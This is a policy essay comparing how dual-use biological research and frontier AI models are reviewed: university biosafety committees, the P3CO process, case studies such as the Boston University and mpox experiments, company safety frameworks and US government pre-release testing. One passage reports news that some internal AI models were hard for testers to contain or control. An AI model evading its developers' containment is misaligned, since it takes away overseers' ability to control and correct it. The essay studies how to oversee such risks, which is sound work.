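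In the newest and smallest trial, run for the *Beam Model Technical Report*, 20 novices had five hours to write a plan for a biological task. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. The difference was not statistically significant, and because every participant had a model, the trial cannot show how much either one helped.

Chan and colleagues conclude that AI now helps more with digital tasks than with physical ones. They warn against comparing effect sizes directly, because the studies measure different things in different people. They also cite a dissenting analysis that concludes hands-on skill is less of an obstacle than these trials suggest. Most of the trials involve novices, whereas a trained biologist may ask better questions and notice more of a model's mistakes.

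Developers must decide before researchers settle this question. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for them. Its own trials had shown notable uplift and contributed to the decision, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Such a rule applies protections when the evidence is uncertain, whereas the rule of Gupta and colleagues leaves the model below the threshold.

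### Dual-use categories for language models

Grinbaum and Adomaitis borrow more directly from biology, rewriting the advisory board's seven categories of 2007 for generative AI. "Enhancing harmful consequences" becomes the use of models for persuasive disinformation, deepfakes or cyberattacks. Disrupting immunity becomes outpacing defences such as watermarks and fact-checking, and resistance to treatment becomes behaviour that is hard to predict or detect. They conclude that research on powerful generative AI, including large language models, should count as dual-use research of concern.

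The proposal would oblige developers to think about misuse early, and its authors also value the political signal. But it is a weak way to choose which models to review. Almost any capable language model can help someone write disinformation, so the first category alone would cover nearly all of them. The biological categories were useful for sorting experiments because most fell outside them, and a biologist can usually say whether a particular experiment is meant to change a virus's host range.

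### One model under the AI definitions

A hypothetical general-purpose model has 200 billion parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens, which took 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 operations. It outscores virologists on written questions. In a trial, novices who use it write better plans than novices with a search engine, but finish no more laboratory tasks.

The European threshold covers the model. The rescinded US order would not have, because the model's training used about a quarter of the order's threshold of 10^26 operations and did not rely mainly on biological sequences. Grinbaum and Adomaitis's categories would cover the model and its weaker competitors.

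The capability thresholds lead to different results. Under Gupta and colleagues' criteria, the model could pass the test for expert-level instruction but fall below the threshold for material uplift. It adds no risk if its developer compares it with an equally able model that anyone can download, but the better plans are a reason for stronger safeguards if the developer must first rule out serious help to novices. A year later, a rival model might match its scores with a tenth of the computation. The two models would get the same result on every capability test, but the rival would start below the European computation threshold, so the Commission would have to designate it individually.

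A clear line works best as a first filter, followed by a judgement about capability or consequences to correct misclassifications. The European rules for general-purpose models have this structure, as did the 2024 US life-science policy. The 2026 policy relies on judgement from the start. Agencies could restore some clarity without bringing back a closed list by publishing worked examples of experiments that clearly do or do not need review, and revising them as new hazards appear. Scientists doing routine work could then quickly see that it doesn't need review, and reviewers would have more time for other cases.

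## Review inside the university or company that does the work

Even a carefully worded government definition depends on someone noticing that an experiment fits it. In American life science, that is usually the scientist who designed the experiment. Colleagues at the same university then check the scientist's judgement, and funders mostly see what those colleagues send them. AI companies work in much the same way. Their staff test a model, and their executives decide what to do about the results.

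### How a project reaches the funder

NIH issued its first guidelines on recombinant DNA nearly 50 years ago. A university that takes NIH money for research with altered or synthetic genetic material must have an institutional biosafety committee, which checks containment, training and procedures. The 2014 dual-use policy added the institutional review entity (IRE), a committee that looks for possible misuse. A university may let all or part of its biosafety committee serve as its IRE, according to *High Risk Research* (2026), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit for Congress.

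Under the 2014 policy, review began when a scientist told the IRE about work with one of the 15 listed agents. If the IRE judged the project to be dual-use research of concern, the university had 30 days to notify the agency funding the research, according to guidance from ASPR, the health department's office for preparedness against biological threats. The IRE, the scientist and the agency then agreed on a risk mitigation plan. The plan might change the experiment's design, tighten security, or add tests of whether existing treatments still work. NIH officials told GAO that NIH would not fund a proposal that the local committee had not approved.

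Much of this work is clerical. In January 2026, according to minutes posted by NIH (2026), the biosafety committee of one of its laboratories told a scientist to tick a different box and correct some typing errors. The committee also discussed whether the experiments had dual-use potential. Members agreed that there was no concern, then agreed that the project met the criteria for review by the IRE. Referring it was sensible because the IRE exists to take a second look, but that look adds less if the same people take it or if they already know that their colleagues saw nothing wrong.

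ASPR's *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework* justifies local review on the grounds that institutions know their own research best. They also know about it early, so a colleague can suggest a safer strain before anyone has applied for a grant, and can find out quickly when an experiment changes direction. The obvious objection is conflict of interest. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, a 2014 article, describes a University of Maryland proposal for independent reviewers with scientific and security expertise, partly because researchers were otherwise judging their own work. Germany had a similar debate, in which its Ethics Council wanted national legislation, while the national academy and the main research funder preferred to extend the work of research ethics committees. Salloch (2018), in *The dual use of research ethics committees*, concluded that professional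 self-governance does not protect biosecurity well enough.

### How many projects reviewers find

Nobody outside government can say how often American IREs found research of concern. NIH told GAO that from December 2017 to June 2024 it supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year that needed review because they involved the listed agents. The health department's agencies tell the White House, but not the public, how many met the full definition and what the scientists did to reduce the risk. GAO asked the department to publish such information, and the department neither agreed nor disagreed. Since June 2025, universities with NIH money have had to post their biosafety committees' minutes, which helps, but a reader would have to piece the national figures together from thousands of pages.

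Surveys give some idea of what the committees might be missing. Gillum, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps*, sent questions to 1,096 biosafety contacts in spring 2024 and heard from 541, 520 of them in the United States. When asked whether their workplace did research subject to the dual-use policy, 126 said yes, 231 said no and 50 did not know. The last group is worrying because these are the people a scientist would ask. Of the 295 who described how they divided their time, only 17 spent most of it on biosecurity, meaning protection against theft and misuse. The rest spent at least half on biosafety, which concerns accidents.

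In the same survey, 63 people said their workplace did research that might generate an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. Yet GAO reports that NIH sent only four projects for department-level review under the P3CO guidance between 2018 and July 2025. The gap suggests that local staff and federal officials were not applying the same definition. It does not prove that universities hid anything, since several respondents may work at the same university, some may have used the term loosely, and some of the research may have had other funders. At the Reno workshop on the 2024 policy, biosafety officers told Gillum and colleagues that two institutions could interpret the same rules differently.

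Scientists themselves seem to be the weaker point. In *Unmet Expectations*, Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025) surveyed researchers at one prestigious US university in early 2022 and analysed 127 responses. They randomly assigned each person one risk (accidents, deliberate misuse or the release of harmful information) and asked how often a typical scientist in the field should consider it and how often they did so themselves. On deliberate misuse, one of 7 faculty members and one of 24 junior researchers and staff met the standard they had set for a typical scientist. The most common answer among the junior group was that they had never, or almost never, thought about it. About 70% of participants had received training on accidents and 13% on deliberate misuse.

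The groups were small and came from a single university, and most participants worked with fairly harmless organisms. A scientist who alters baker's yeast, for example, may not need to think about terrorism very often. Still, 82% of those asked about misuse agreed that considering it was their responsibility, at least unofficially. Few of these scientists had made a habit of considering misuse, and a system that relies on scientists to flag their own work depends on that habit.

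### Boston University and the unreported experiment

In October 2022 Mohsan Saeed and colleagues at Boston University posted a paper on why the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus made people less ill than earlier variants. They had made a hybrid of the original virus and Omicron and given it to mice that are very sensitive to the disease. The hybrid killed 80% of the mice, while the original virus had killed all such mice in earlier research (Zimmer and Mueller, 2022). The Daily Mail announced a deadly new strain with an 80% kill rate. The NIH official in charge of microbiology grants then said publicly that the university should have talked to the agency beforehand.

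The university's safety committee and the city's public health commission had both approved the experiments. The dispute was about whether this local review should have led to federal review. The official, Emily Erbelding, said in The Hill's *NIH looking into Boston University's COVID-19 research* that her staff would have wanted to discuss the plans and, if they met the P3CO definition, send them to the department's committee. The university replied that it had paid for the work itself and that the guidance covered only federally funded research.

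The paper acknowledged five NIH grants, which made this harder to believe. On 20 October, NIH (2022) asked the university to explain why by the 25th. Gloria Waters (2022), the university's head of research, replied on the 25th that the team had been right to cite two equipment grants but wrong to cite the other three, which did not cover the study. According to *BU Responds to NIH Funding Clarification Request after False Stories*, in the university's publication The Brink, the new work drew on expertise and information from those three grants. In Offord's *US Agency to Look into Project on Modified Coronavirus*, the team's director maintains that the team had no duty to tell the agency, but concedes that "it is a murky world".

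If the university described its funding correctly, it broke no rule, but experts disagreed about whether the experiment deserved federal review. Syra Madad, a member of the federal biosecurity advisory board, told Zimmer and Mueller that it seemed to her to meet the criteria for review. Jesse Bloom, a virologist, thought the hybrid was unlikely to pose a serious threat if it escaped, because the viruses then infecting people had evolved well beyond both of its parent strains. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration had also published a similar study without department-level review. The agency said they had set out to understand the virus, not to make it more potent. Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins answered that any work that could be expected to produce an enhanced pathogen needs review. His argument is stronger, because the researchers' intent does not change how dangerous the resulting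 virus is.

The Boston case is therefore good evidence of a gap in the rules, but weak evidence that a university concealed research. A scientist could do two very similar experiments in the same building, one with a federal grant and one with university money, and only the first would go to federal reviewers. There is no sign that the Boston team chose its funding to avoid review, but another team could easily have done so.

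### The mpox proposal at NIH

The other suspected failure took place inside NIH, the agency that had complained about Boston. In September 2022 Bernard Moss, a scientist at NIH's National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, told Science magazine about a planned study of mpox, formerly called monkeypox. He meant to find out why one type of the virus is deadlier by moving some of its genes into a milder type that spreads more easily. Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked for details. In two letters and at a meeting during 2023, Moss and health officials told them that nobody had formally proposed or planned the experiment.

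But minutes showed that NIH's own biosafety committee had approved the proposal on 30 June 2015, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Republicans Press HHS and NIH over Withheld Documents* (2024). Axios (2024) reported that the health department eventually admitted the approval. In The Hill's *House GOP says health officials misled investigation of mpox research*, a spokesperson insists that nobody ever carried out the experiment, while the committee's Republican staff complain that the department has produced no documents to support this. One party's staff wrote the report, so its harsher language needs some discounting, though the minutes do not.

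As in Boston, local reviewers had seen the project but had no clear duty to send it further. The Washington Examiner's *House Republicans accuse HHS of lying about lethal mpox project* explains that mpox did not count as a pathogen with pandemic potential, and the P3CO guidance was in any case two years away. The staff report nevertheless estimated that the altered virus could have killed 10% to 15% of the people it infected. The case shows the effect of a narrow definition, and what can happen when the scientist, the reviewers and the people who answer questions from Congress all belong to one organisation. For more than a year, lawmakers could not get an accurate answer to a simple question about a record the organisation already held.

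### The weakened viruses in Pittsburgh

Local reviewers can also be too strict. Seema Lakdawala opened an influenza laboratory at the University of Pittsburgh in 2015, a year after a series of accidents in federal laboratories, and cut back her work with dangerous pathogens. In Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work*, she describes receiving a shipment of bird influenza viruses in 2017. The strains were weakened and so safer to handle, but the university's biosafety officers insisted that they were select agents and came with the police to confiscate them. The FBI called her soon afterwards, and she hired a lawyer. She says the university eventually accepted that the viruses were not dangerous. The university told Undark that it had followed all appropriate protocols and consulted federal regulators.

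If her account is right, the seizure removed almost no risk, because the strains carried almost none. It did deter useful work. Lakdawala, who has since moved to Emory University, says that virologists now avoid experiments that may matter for public health, and that she will not risk another call from the FBI. This is one scientist's account, but the officers' incentives are easy to understand. An officer who lets a select agent through may face a federal inquiry, while one who seizes a harmless virus risks little more than annoying a young professor.

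### What the rules of 2026 change

The policy of July 2026 keeps local review and greatly expands it. Before applying for federal money, a scientist must now state in writing whether the project is dangerous gain-of-function research or could become so. If it might be, the scientist and the IRE analyse its risks and benefits before the application goes in. If an agency is considering funding the project, they prepare a fuller assessment and a mitigation plan. The plan must show how the scientists will change the experiment so that no dangerous gain-of-function research takes place, which is a narrower purpose than it had in 2014.

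An IRE must have at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest in the research under review. The U.S. Government encourages but does not require universities to add local residents. A designated official certifies every application under penalty of law. Grant terms will also make compliance material to payment under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses and private citizens sue on its behalf, so a junior researcher who knows about an undeclared experiment will have a strong reason to report it.

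Universities must have their IREs in place by 16 January 2027, but the policy is not entirely clear about which universities need one. One passage requires an IRE only where federally funded research has dangerous potential, and another requires one at every institution with any federal life-science money. Under the second passage, a small college whose only federal grant is for studying oak trees might need five experts on pathogens.

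The government also allows for checks on scientists who report nothing. The new central review body may audit a random sample of up to 25% of negative attestations each year, and funding agencies must look for mislabelled projects. Random audits alone will not find many. In the earlier invented example, 20 of 10,000 proposals were dangerous. If scientists recognise only half of the 20, the other ten lie among some 9,500 negative attestations, and the IRE never reviews them, however expert its members are. Auditors who read a quarter of these attestations would check about 2,400 proposals to find two or three dangerous ones. The threat of an audit may make scientists more honest, but it cannot help those who have not noticed the problem. Auditors would find more dangerous proposals by concentrating on laboratories that work with pathogens.

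Two of the changes bear directly on the Boston case. Every year, universities must report to their main federal funder any potentially dangerous work they pay for themselves, and they must have a way to find such work. But the report may arrive after the experiment is over, and the central body reviews only research that an agency is considering for funding. The federal government would therefore learn about the next such experiment but might not be able to stop it.

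NIH also wants to widen the work of the biosafety committees. Its *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, proposes that they oversee laboratory research with any biohazard that may threaten human health, including unmodified natural pathogens and toxins. The draft policy covers all such research at an institution with any NIH funding, whoever pays for the project. In return, NIH promises less paperwork for low-risk research. Comments closed on 19 October, and the policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version. The change would make it harder to escape local review by switching funders, though a company with no NIH money would still not be covered.

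None of this protects the next person in Lakdawala's position. The new penalties are for failing to report, and the policy has none for raising a false alarm.

### The cost of review and where the work goes

*Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*, by Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues (2018), is the most direct attempt to assess the burden of such rules. The team spoke with university researchers, safety staff, public health laboratories and companies about the select agent regulations and the federal dual-use policies. Participants described delays that led researchers to switch to unregulated topics. Some institutions had given up select agent research altogether, citing the expense of security and the growing paperwork. Others had taken fewer trainees and visiting scientists. The team also warned that trained people might take their skills abroad.

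The study was a first attempt and has large gaps. The team spoke to a limited number of people, could not tell how common each problem was, and made no quantitative estimates. They were looking for the rules' negative effects and did not try to measure how much risk the rules had removed. The select agent regulations are law and involve background checks, so the findings about them do not apply directly to an IRE. Those findings show that deterrence and displacement can happen, but they give no value for s, the share of stopped work that reappears elsewhere.

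A university spends staff time reviewing every proposal that might fall under a policy, including the many that turn out not to. In the invented example, a screen sent 517 proposals to reviewers, and 18 of them were dangerous. At ten hours each, the reviews would take 5,170 hours, or about 290 for every dangerous proposal found. Some universities have no staff to do this work. Of the 392 people who told Gillum and colleagues how many biosafety or biosecurity staff worked at their institution, 87 said one or none.

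Local review has one advantage on the test of displacement, because it mostly changes projects and seldom stops them. If a committee persuades a scientist to use a weaker strain, the work continues in the same place with less risk, and the scientist has no reason to move. Such changes probably account for most of the benefit of local review, though no one has published how many mitigation plans meaningfully altered an experiment. Heavier penalties could reduce this advantage by making universities more inclined to refuse projects than to negotiate changes.

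### Review inside AI companies

The big AI developers review their own models under safety frameworks, which are public documents that set capability thresholds and the safeguards each one calls for. Staff test a model during and after training. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group studies the results and makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees the process. Anthropic's 2024 policy gave the decision to the chief executive and a designated safety officer, who had to inform the board. When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card describing the tests, results and safeguards.

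Company staff have the same advantages as a university committee, but to a greater degree. They can test a model for months with its safeguards off, look at its training data and watch how colleagues use it. Internal review has also led to burdensome precautions, as when Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 in 2025 without being sure that the model needed them. Outsiders can learn much more about a model from its system card than most universities reveal about a virus.

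The conflict of interest is worse at AI companies. A professor on an IRE gains little if a colleague's grant goes ahead, whereas employees who review a model usually own shares in the company that wants to sell it, and their recommendation goes to executives who are racing competitors. No outside funder waits for the committee's approval. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but each developer writes its own and can change it. The state also penalises false statements about catastrophic risk, a rule that resembles the certification universities must now make.

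From 2023, Anthropic's policy committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. In November, critics cited that decision in a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised the statement, which The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

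The best argument for dropping the commitment is displacement. If one developer stops and its rivals train equally capable models with less care, s is close to 1, r is above 1 and the pause makes matters worse. OpenAI's framework similarly lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. But rivals need time to catch up with a leader that stops, and a few months can be valuable if defenders use them. A firm commitment also strengthens the reviewers, because they can point to a rule the company has already accepted instead of having to win the commercial argument again for each model.

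That argument now seems to be going on inside both companies. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (24 November 2026) that many staff doubted whether the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. These were well ahead of the models on sale, and testers had found them hard to contain or control. Some staff expected to solve the problem, and others wanted training to stop. They were also debating whether to reserve future models for internal use. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, but that a model is not safe merely because it stays inside the company.

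Staff doubts suggest that internal testing is finding problems early, as it is meant to, though they do not prove that the models are dangerous. Anthropic's reply also points to a weakness in reviews that concentrate on release. A model kept inside the company can still do harm there or be stolen, and outsiders normally get no system card until the developer releases the model. The public therefore learned of these concerns from a news site. Biosafety committees must approve an experiment before it begins, whether or not it will be published, and their minutes are now public. AI developers could likewise review a model before their own staff use it, and publish the results even for models they decide not to release.

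## Outside review before funding or release

Members of a university committee judge their colleagues' experiments, and staff at an AI company judge a product their employer wants to sell. One remedy for this conflict of interest is to let outsiders decide before a funder pays for the experiment or a company releases the model. From 2018, the US health department did this for a few pathogen proposals under the 2017 P3CO guidance. In 2026 the government also began reviewing AI models, much faster and with fewer published rules.

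### The route through P3CO

The department already had some practice. In 2013, according to Wolinetz, it began reviewing proposals that might produce an H5N1 bird flu virus able to spread through the air between mammals. It issued a wider framework on 19 December 2017, and NIH lifted the funding pause that had begun in 2014. The framework, which the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-376* reprints, took a proposal through five steps:

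1. Outside scientists judged its scientific merit, as they would for any other grant. A proposal that they rated too low to fund went no further.
2. Staff at the funding agency, which in practice meant NIH, decided whether they could reasonably anticipate that the project would create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. If so, they referred it to the department.
3. A committee of federal officials reviewed it. Its members knew about infectious disease, security, public health, biosafety, policy and communications, but the department did not publish their names.
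4. The committee recommended that the agency fund the project, refuse it, or fund it only with changes to the experiments or with extra precautions.
5. The agency made the final decision and wrote any conditions into the terms of the grant.

The committee had eight criteria. Independent experts had to have found the research scientifically sound. The pathogen had to be a credible source of a future human pandemic, since there is little point in preparing for a virus that nature is unlikely to produce. The benefits had to justify the risks, and the research qualified only if no safer method could answer the question equally well. The laboratory had to be able to work safely and respond quickly to an accident. The scientists had to communicate their results responsibly, the type of grant had to allow continuing oversight, and the work had to be ethically justifiable.

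Reviewers can check a laboratory's equipment and safety record. They have much less evidence when they weigh an unproven benefit against an unlikely catastrophe, or guess whether a safer experiment would have been good enough.

Wolinetz thinks the process was suitably rigorous. The review took place before NIH had committed any money, so officials could refuse a project outright or make precautions a condition of the grant. The timing also explains the secrecy. NIH keeps unfunded applications confidential to protect the applicants' ideas, so the department could not easily tell the public what it was reviewing.

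### Four referrals

By GAO's count, NIH referred four projects to the committee between 2018 and July 2025. In 2018 the committee approved two, from Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands, whose H5N1 experiments had started the debate. The public learned of the approvals from Science magazine in February 2019. The other two appear to be an H7N9 influenza proposal and a coronavirus proposal whose researchers later spoke to journalists. If so, the record is two approvals, one refusal, and one project that went ahead only with a weakened virus.

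The number may be small because few laboratories do this research. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who served on the government's biosecurity advisory board, told Undark that perhaps a dozen do so worldwide, a handful of them in the United States. But the committee saw only the proposals that NIH staff chose to send. In *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), GAO found that the department had no standard for what staff should "reasonably anticipate", so agencies could apply the test differently and the department could not be sure it was seeing every proposal it should. GAO asked for a standard and for more public information about how the committee worked.

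The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (2023) reached similar conclusions the same month. It thought the department's review was generally sound, but that the definition of research needing review was too narrow and could miss some work that makes a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic. It wanted officials to judge a project by what it might produce, regardless of the technique the scientists planned to use. It also found that scientists and their institutions had too small a role in identifying and overseeing such work. It proposed, among other things, extending review to pathogens likely to be moderately transmissible or virulent, where the guidance had specified highly transmissible and highly virulent ones.

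The board delivered its 13 recommendations rather late. The health journalists Vaida and Haelle recount that officials had wanted the advice before 2020, shelved the work when the pandemic began and revived it in February 2022. By then the committee had been deciding cases for four years. Its four cases also gave applicants very little to learn from. There was probably no earlier case involving a similar virus, and the department would not have published the reasoning anyway.

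### A coronavirus proposal and an influenza proposal

One applicant, who asked for anonymity, gave Undark a rare account of going through the process. In 2021 the scientist's team found a region of the COVID-19 virus that often mutated as the virus spread among people. With their university's approval, they compared a weakened version of the original virus with a copy of it that carried some of those mutations. The copy grew better and made animals sicker, though it still grew less well than the original, unweakened virus. In February 2022 the team asked NIH for money to find out why the mutations helped the virus.

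NIH's scientific reviewers liked the proposal but said it needed P3CO review. The team objected that its weakened virus could never compete with the strains already infecting people worldwide, but NIH overruled it. Nobody could give the team a template for the safety file. "We had to craft what we thought they wanted," the scientist said. After hundreds of hours of work and more than a year of exchanges with officials, the team submitted the file in January 2024. In July it learned that the committee had refused the project, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful.

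Only the applicant has described the case in detail, and the health department did not answer Undark's specific questions. Imperiale said he would need to know more before judging whether the work was risky enough for special review. That judgment depends on what the virus is compared with. The mutations made it more dangerous than its weakened parent, but apparently not more dangerous than what millions of people had already caught. Imperiale had no doubt that the delay was too long, and thought even a three-month wait between replies was excessive.

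A slow review can create its own grounds for refusal. In an invented example, a project's expected benefit is four times its expected harm on the day the scientists apply, and the benefit halves every year because the virus keeps evolving. If the harm stays the same, the ratio after t years is

4 × 2^(−t).

After 23 months, when the team submitted its file, the ratio is 1.06 and the project still narrowly passes. After 29 months, when the committee refused, the ratio is 0.75 and the project fails. Two committees with the same standards and evidence would have reached opposite decisions because one was slower. In reality, the risk probably fell too as more people became immune, so the true ratio may have dropped less than this.

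Troy Sutton, a virologist at Pennsylvania State University, gave reviewers a harder case. He studied H7N9, a bird influenza that had infected nearly 1,600 people by late 2017 and killed about 600 of them. In his laboratory the virus sometimes passed between ferrets in neighbouring cages and acquired new mutations on the way. In 2018 he proposed to test whether those mutations helped it spread. If they did, health officials could look for them in wild strains. Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research* reports that the review took three years and ended in a refusal, with NIH allowing him to use only a weakened strain. He found that the mutations changed the virus, but he tested them in laboratory dishes instead of live animals, so he still does not know whether they make it transmissible.

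The reviewers reduced the risk. The work stayed in the same laboratory but used a safer virus, so in the earlier formula almost all of it reappeared (s near 1) at far lower risk (r well below 1). But the change left Sutton's question unanswered. How valuable that answer would have been depends on an old dispute. Lipsitch doubts that mutations found in a laboratory are the ones a virus will acquire in the wild. Sutton replies that the exact mutations matter less than what they do. The two H5N1 laboratories found different mutations in the same protein, and he says scientists now check that protein in new H5N1 strains and prioritize strains with such changes for vaccine development.

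Neither scientist is known to have taken the refused work abroad. Ralph Baric, a coronavirus researcher at the University of North Carolina, fears that American restrictions will push virology towards countries with weaker rules, and the anonymous applicant wondered who would do the work if Americans didn't. These worries are reasonable, but they are not yet evidence that research has moved. The evidence that the process deterred people is better. Sutton says he is not doing or planning any gain-of-function research at present, and Felicia Goodrum, a virologist at the University of Arizona, has colleagues who stopped coronavirus or influenza work for up to six months during reviews. Scientists who drop an idea before they apply are not included in the count of referrals, so P3CO may have stopped far more work, dangerous and harmless, than its four cases suggest.

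### Horsepox and private money

P3CO applied only to research that the department might fund, so it could miss privately funded work like an experiment already done in Canada. In 2016 David Evans and a colleague at the University of Alberta made a live horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Tonix Pharmaceuticals, a New York company, paid for the work because it wanted a safer smallpox vaccine. Horsepox isn't known to be a serious danger to people, and it may no longer exist in nature. But it is closely related to smallpox, which killed hundreds of millions of people before its eradication, and many biosecurity experts objected that the experiment made it easier to imagine someone bringing smallpox back. The team published the results in PLOS ONE in 2018.

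No US agency was funding the horsepox project, so none had a say in it. American officials might have let it through even if they had been funding it, because horsepox was not among the 15 agents listed in the dual-use policy, and the pause then in force covered only influenza and two coronaviruses. Evans's privately funded work was still subject to some government control, because Canada licenses laboratories that handle human pathogens regardless of who pays for their work. But such a licence is mainly a check on laboratory safety and security, and it does not require anyone to judge whether an experiment would do more harm than good.

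U.S. Right to Know says in *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*, its report on the advisory board's draft findings, that privately funded research with pandemic risks happens largely out of public view. This makes displacement very hard to detect. A foreign company does not have to tell the US government when it funds a project that NIH has refused.

### The review body of 2026

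American scientists had an uncertain year before the government replaced P3CO. The executive order of May 2025 gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found it unclear whether, in the meantime, the older policies still governed the research that the 2024 policy would have covered. The replacement arrived in July 2026, well after the deadline.

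In it, the U.S. Government promises one "independent third-party review body" for all federal agencies. Its members will come from fields that include microbiology, clinical medicine, ethics, cybersecurity and law enforcement. Unlike the P3CO committee, the body must publish its members' names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. It must also report publicly every year on its recommendations, leaving out sensitive details. FASEB's *Washington Update*, a newsletter from a federation of biology societies, explains that the agencies will send their own annual reports to the President's science, national security and budget officials.

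Publishing reviewers' names may make recruitment harder. Goodrum told Undark that many of her colleagues had grown hesitant to speak publicly about such research, mostly for fear of retaliation and harassment. A reviewer who approves an unpopular experiment might have the same fear. On balance, the names are worth publishing, because without them outsiders cannot check for conflicts of interest or missing expertise.

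Funding agencies set up the new body, decide which proposals to send it and make the decision after hearing its recommendation, so the change is smaller than 虎嗅网 suggests when it presents the body as a replacement for review by the funders. However, the agencies must give the body the scientists' written declarations about proposals they are considering, including those that declare no concern, and it may audit a sample. Unlike the P3CO committee, it therefore has some chance of finding a proposal that an agency should have referred.

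The P3CO committee could approve a dangerous experiment if it thought the benefits large enough, and it did so twice. The new body must instead make sure that a project will not turn into dangerous gain-of-function research, which no agency may fund. Scientists can still argue that their work will help to produce a vaccine, because the policy allows reviewers to weigh that benefit when they decide what counts as dangerous. But the two H5N1 projects of 2018 would probably now be ineligible. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal, chief strategy officer of the microbiologists' society ASM, objected to prohibition and said that the government should invest in facilities and training so that scientists can do the work safely.

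The body should make its recommendation within 90 days "to the extent practicable". It can finish in 30 days if senior officials ask for a quick review because of a declared health or farming emergency, or because the research is critical to national security. The coronavirus team spent 23 months preparing its file, then waited about six more for a verdict. Because the 90 days start only when the body receives the full file, the limit would have cut the team's total time from about 29 months to 26. A standard form, with a list of what each kind of project must submit, might have saved the team a year.

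The policy includes no penalty for late reviews and no appeal process, but applicants who break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

Officials had until 18 October to establish the review body and until November to issue guidance, and it is not clear that they met either deadline. The guidance deadline is itself uncertain, because one passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days and another gives them 180, which would run to 16 January 2027. Any delay keeps paused projects on hold, because NIH has said that it will process them only when both the guidance and the review body exist. A scientist whose tuberculosis grant stopped in 2025 may therefore have waited more than a year without any reviewer assessing the science under the new rules.

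The policy still leaves out most private research. The government warns institutions without federal funding that they may be less eligible for grants and contracts later if they don't adopt equivalent procedures, but a company that never wants either can ignore the warning. CIDRAP reports that an interagency group will explore rules for privately funded work. The policy's seventh outcome covers the reconstruction of extinct agents, so an American university that wanted federal money for a project like the horsepox one would now have to persuade reviewers that it could not cause serious harm, while a foreign university funded by a company would still not need their approval.

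### Government review of AI models

AI developers rarely need government money, so the US government has had to find other ways to influence them. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that calls for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it is not intended to require licences.

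On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, the laws that restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare, a national security law publication, argues in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) that the result is a licensing system in practice.

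A developer that has watched a rival lose its two best products overnight seems to have a strong reason to volunteer for review. Wolinetz describes something similar in biology, where universities follow NIH's safety guidelines as strictly as law because they fear losing their grants. Universities can read those guidelines, but in November The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials would not disclose how the AI framework works.

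There are good reasons to keep some of it confidential, since a test report may describe an unrepaired security flaw or reveal a company's trade secrets, just as a grant application contains unpublished ideas. Officials can still publish their criteria, procedure and time limits. The health department published all eight of its P3CO criteria while keeping the proposals secret. In late 2024 the US and UK AI safety institutes even published joint reports on their pre-release tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

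Thirty days is enough for a government laboratory to run written tests, try to get past a model's safeguards and look for hacking ability. It is too short for the best test of biological uplift, a trial with novices in a physical laboratory. Active Site's took eight weeks, not counting analysis of the results. Officials could start such a trial earlier, on an unfinished version of the model, or accept weaker evidence. A longer review would be hard to justify for most models. Leading open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, so a review as slow as the coronavirus team's would end long after anyone could download an equally capable model.

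For the same reason, the 19-day withdrawal can have given Anthropic and the government only a little time. If they used it to repair a safeguard that attackers could otherwise have defeated, the withdrawal may have lowered the risk a lot. If they only exchanged letters, it hardly hindered attackers, while users went without two useful models. Officials have not explained enough for outsiders to tell which happened, and nobody has published figures on how many users switched to other models in the meantime.

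AI models are also reviewed later than grants. NIH staff review a plan, and the scientists do not start work until they are funded. A government tester sees a finished model that employees may have been using for months, so delaying its release does little to reduce the risks inside the company.

### Anthropic's draft bill and the European rules

Anthropic has proposed its own formal procedure in a confidential bill, which it had been circulating in Congress before Politico published it in October 2026. The government could block a model only after showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Model evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.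 Anthropic said that the bill's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

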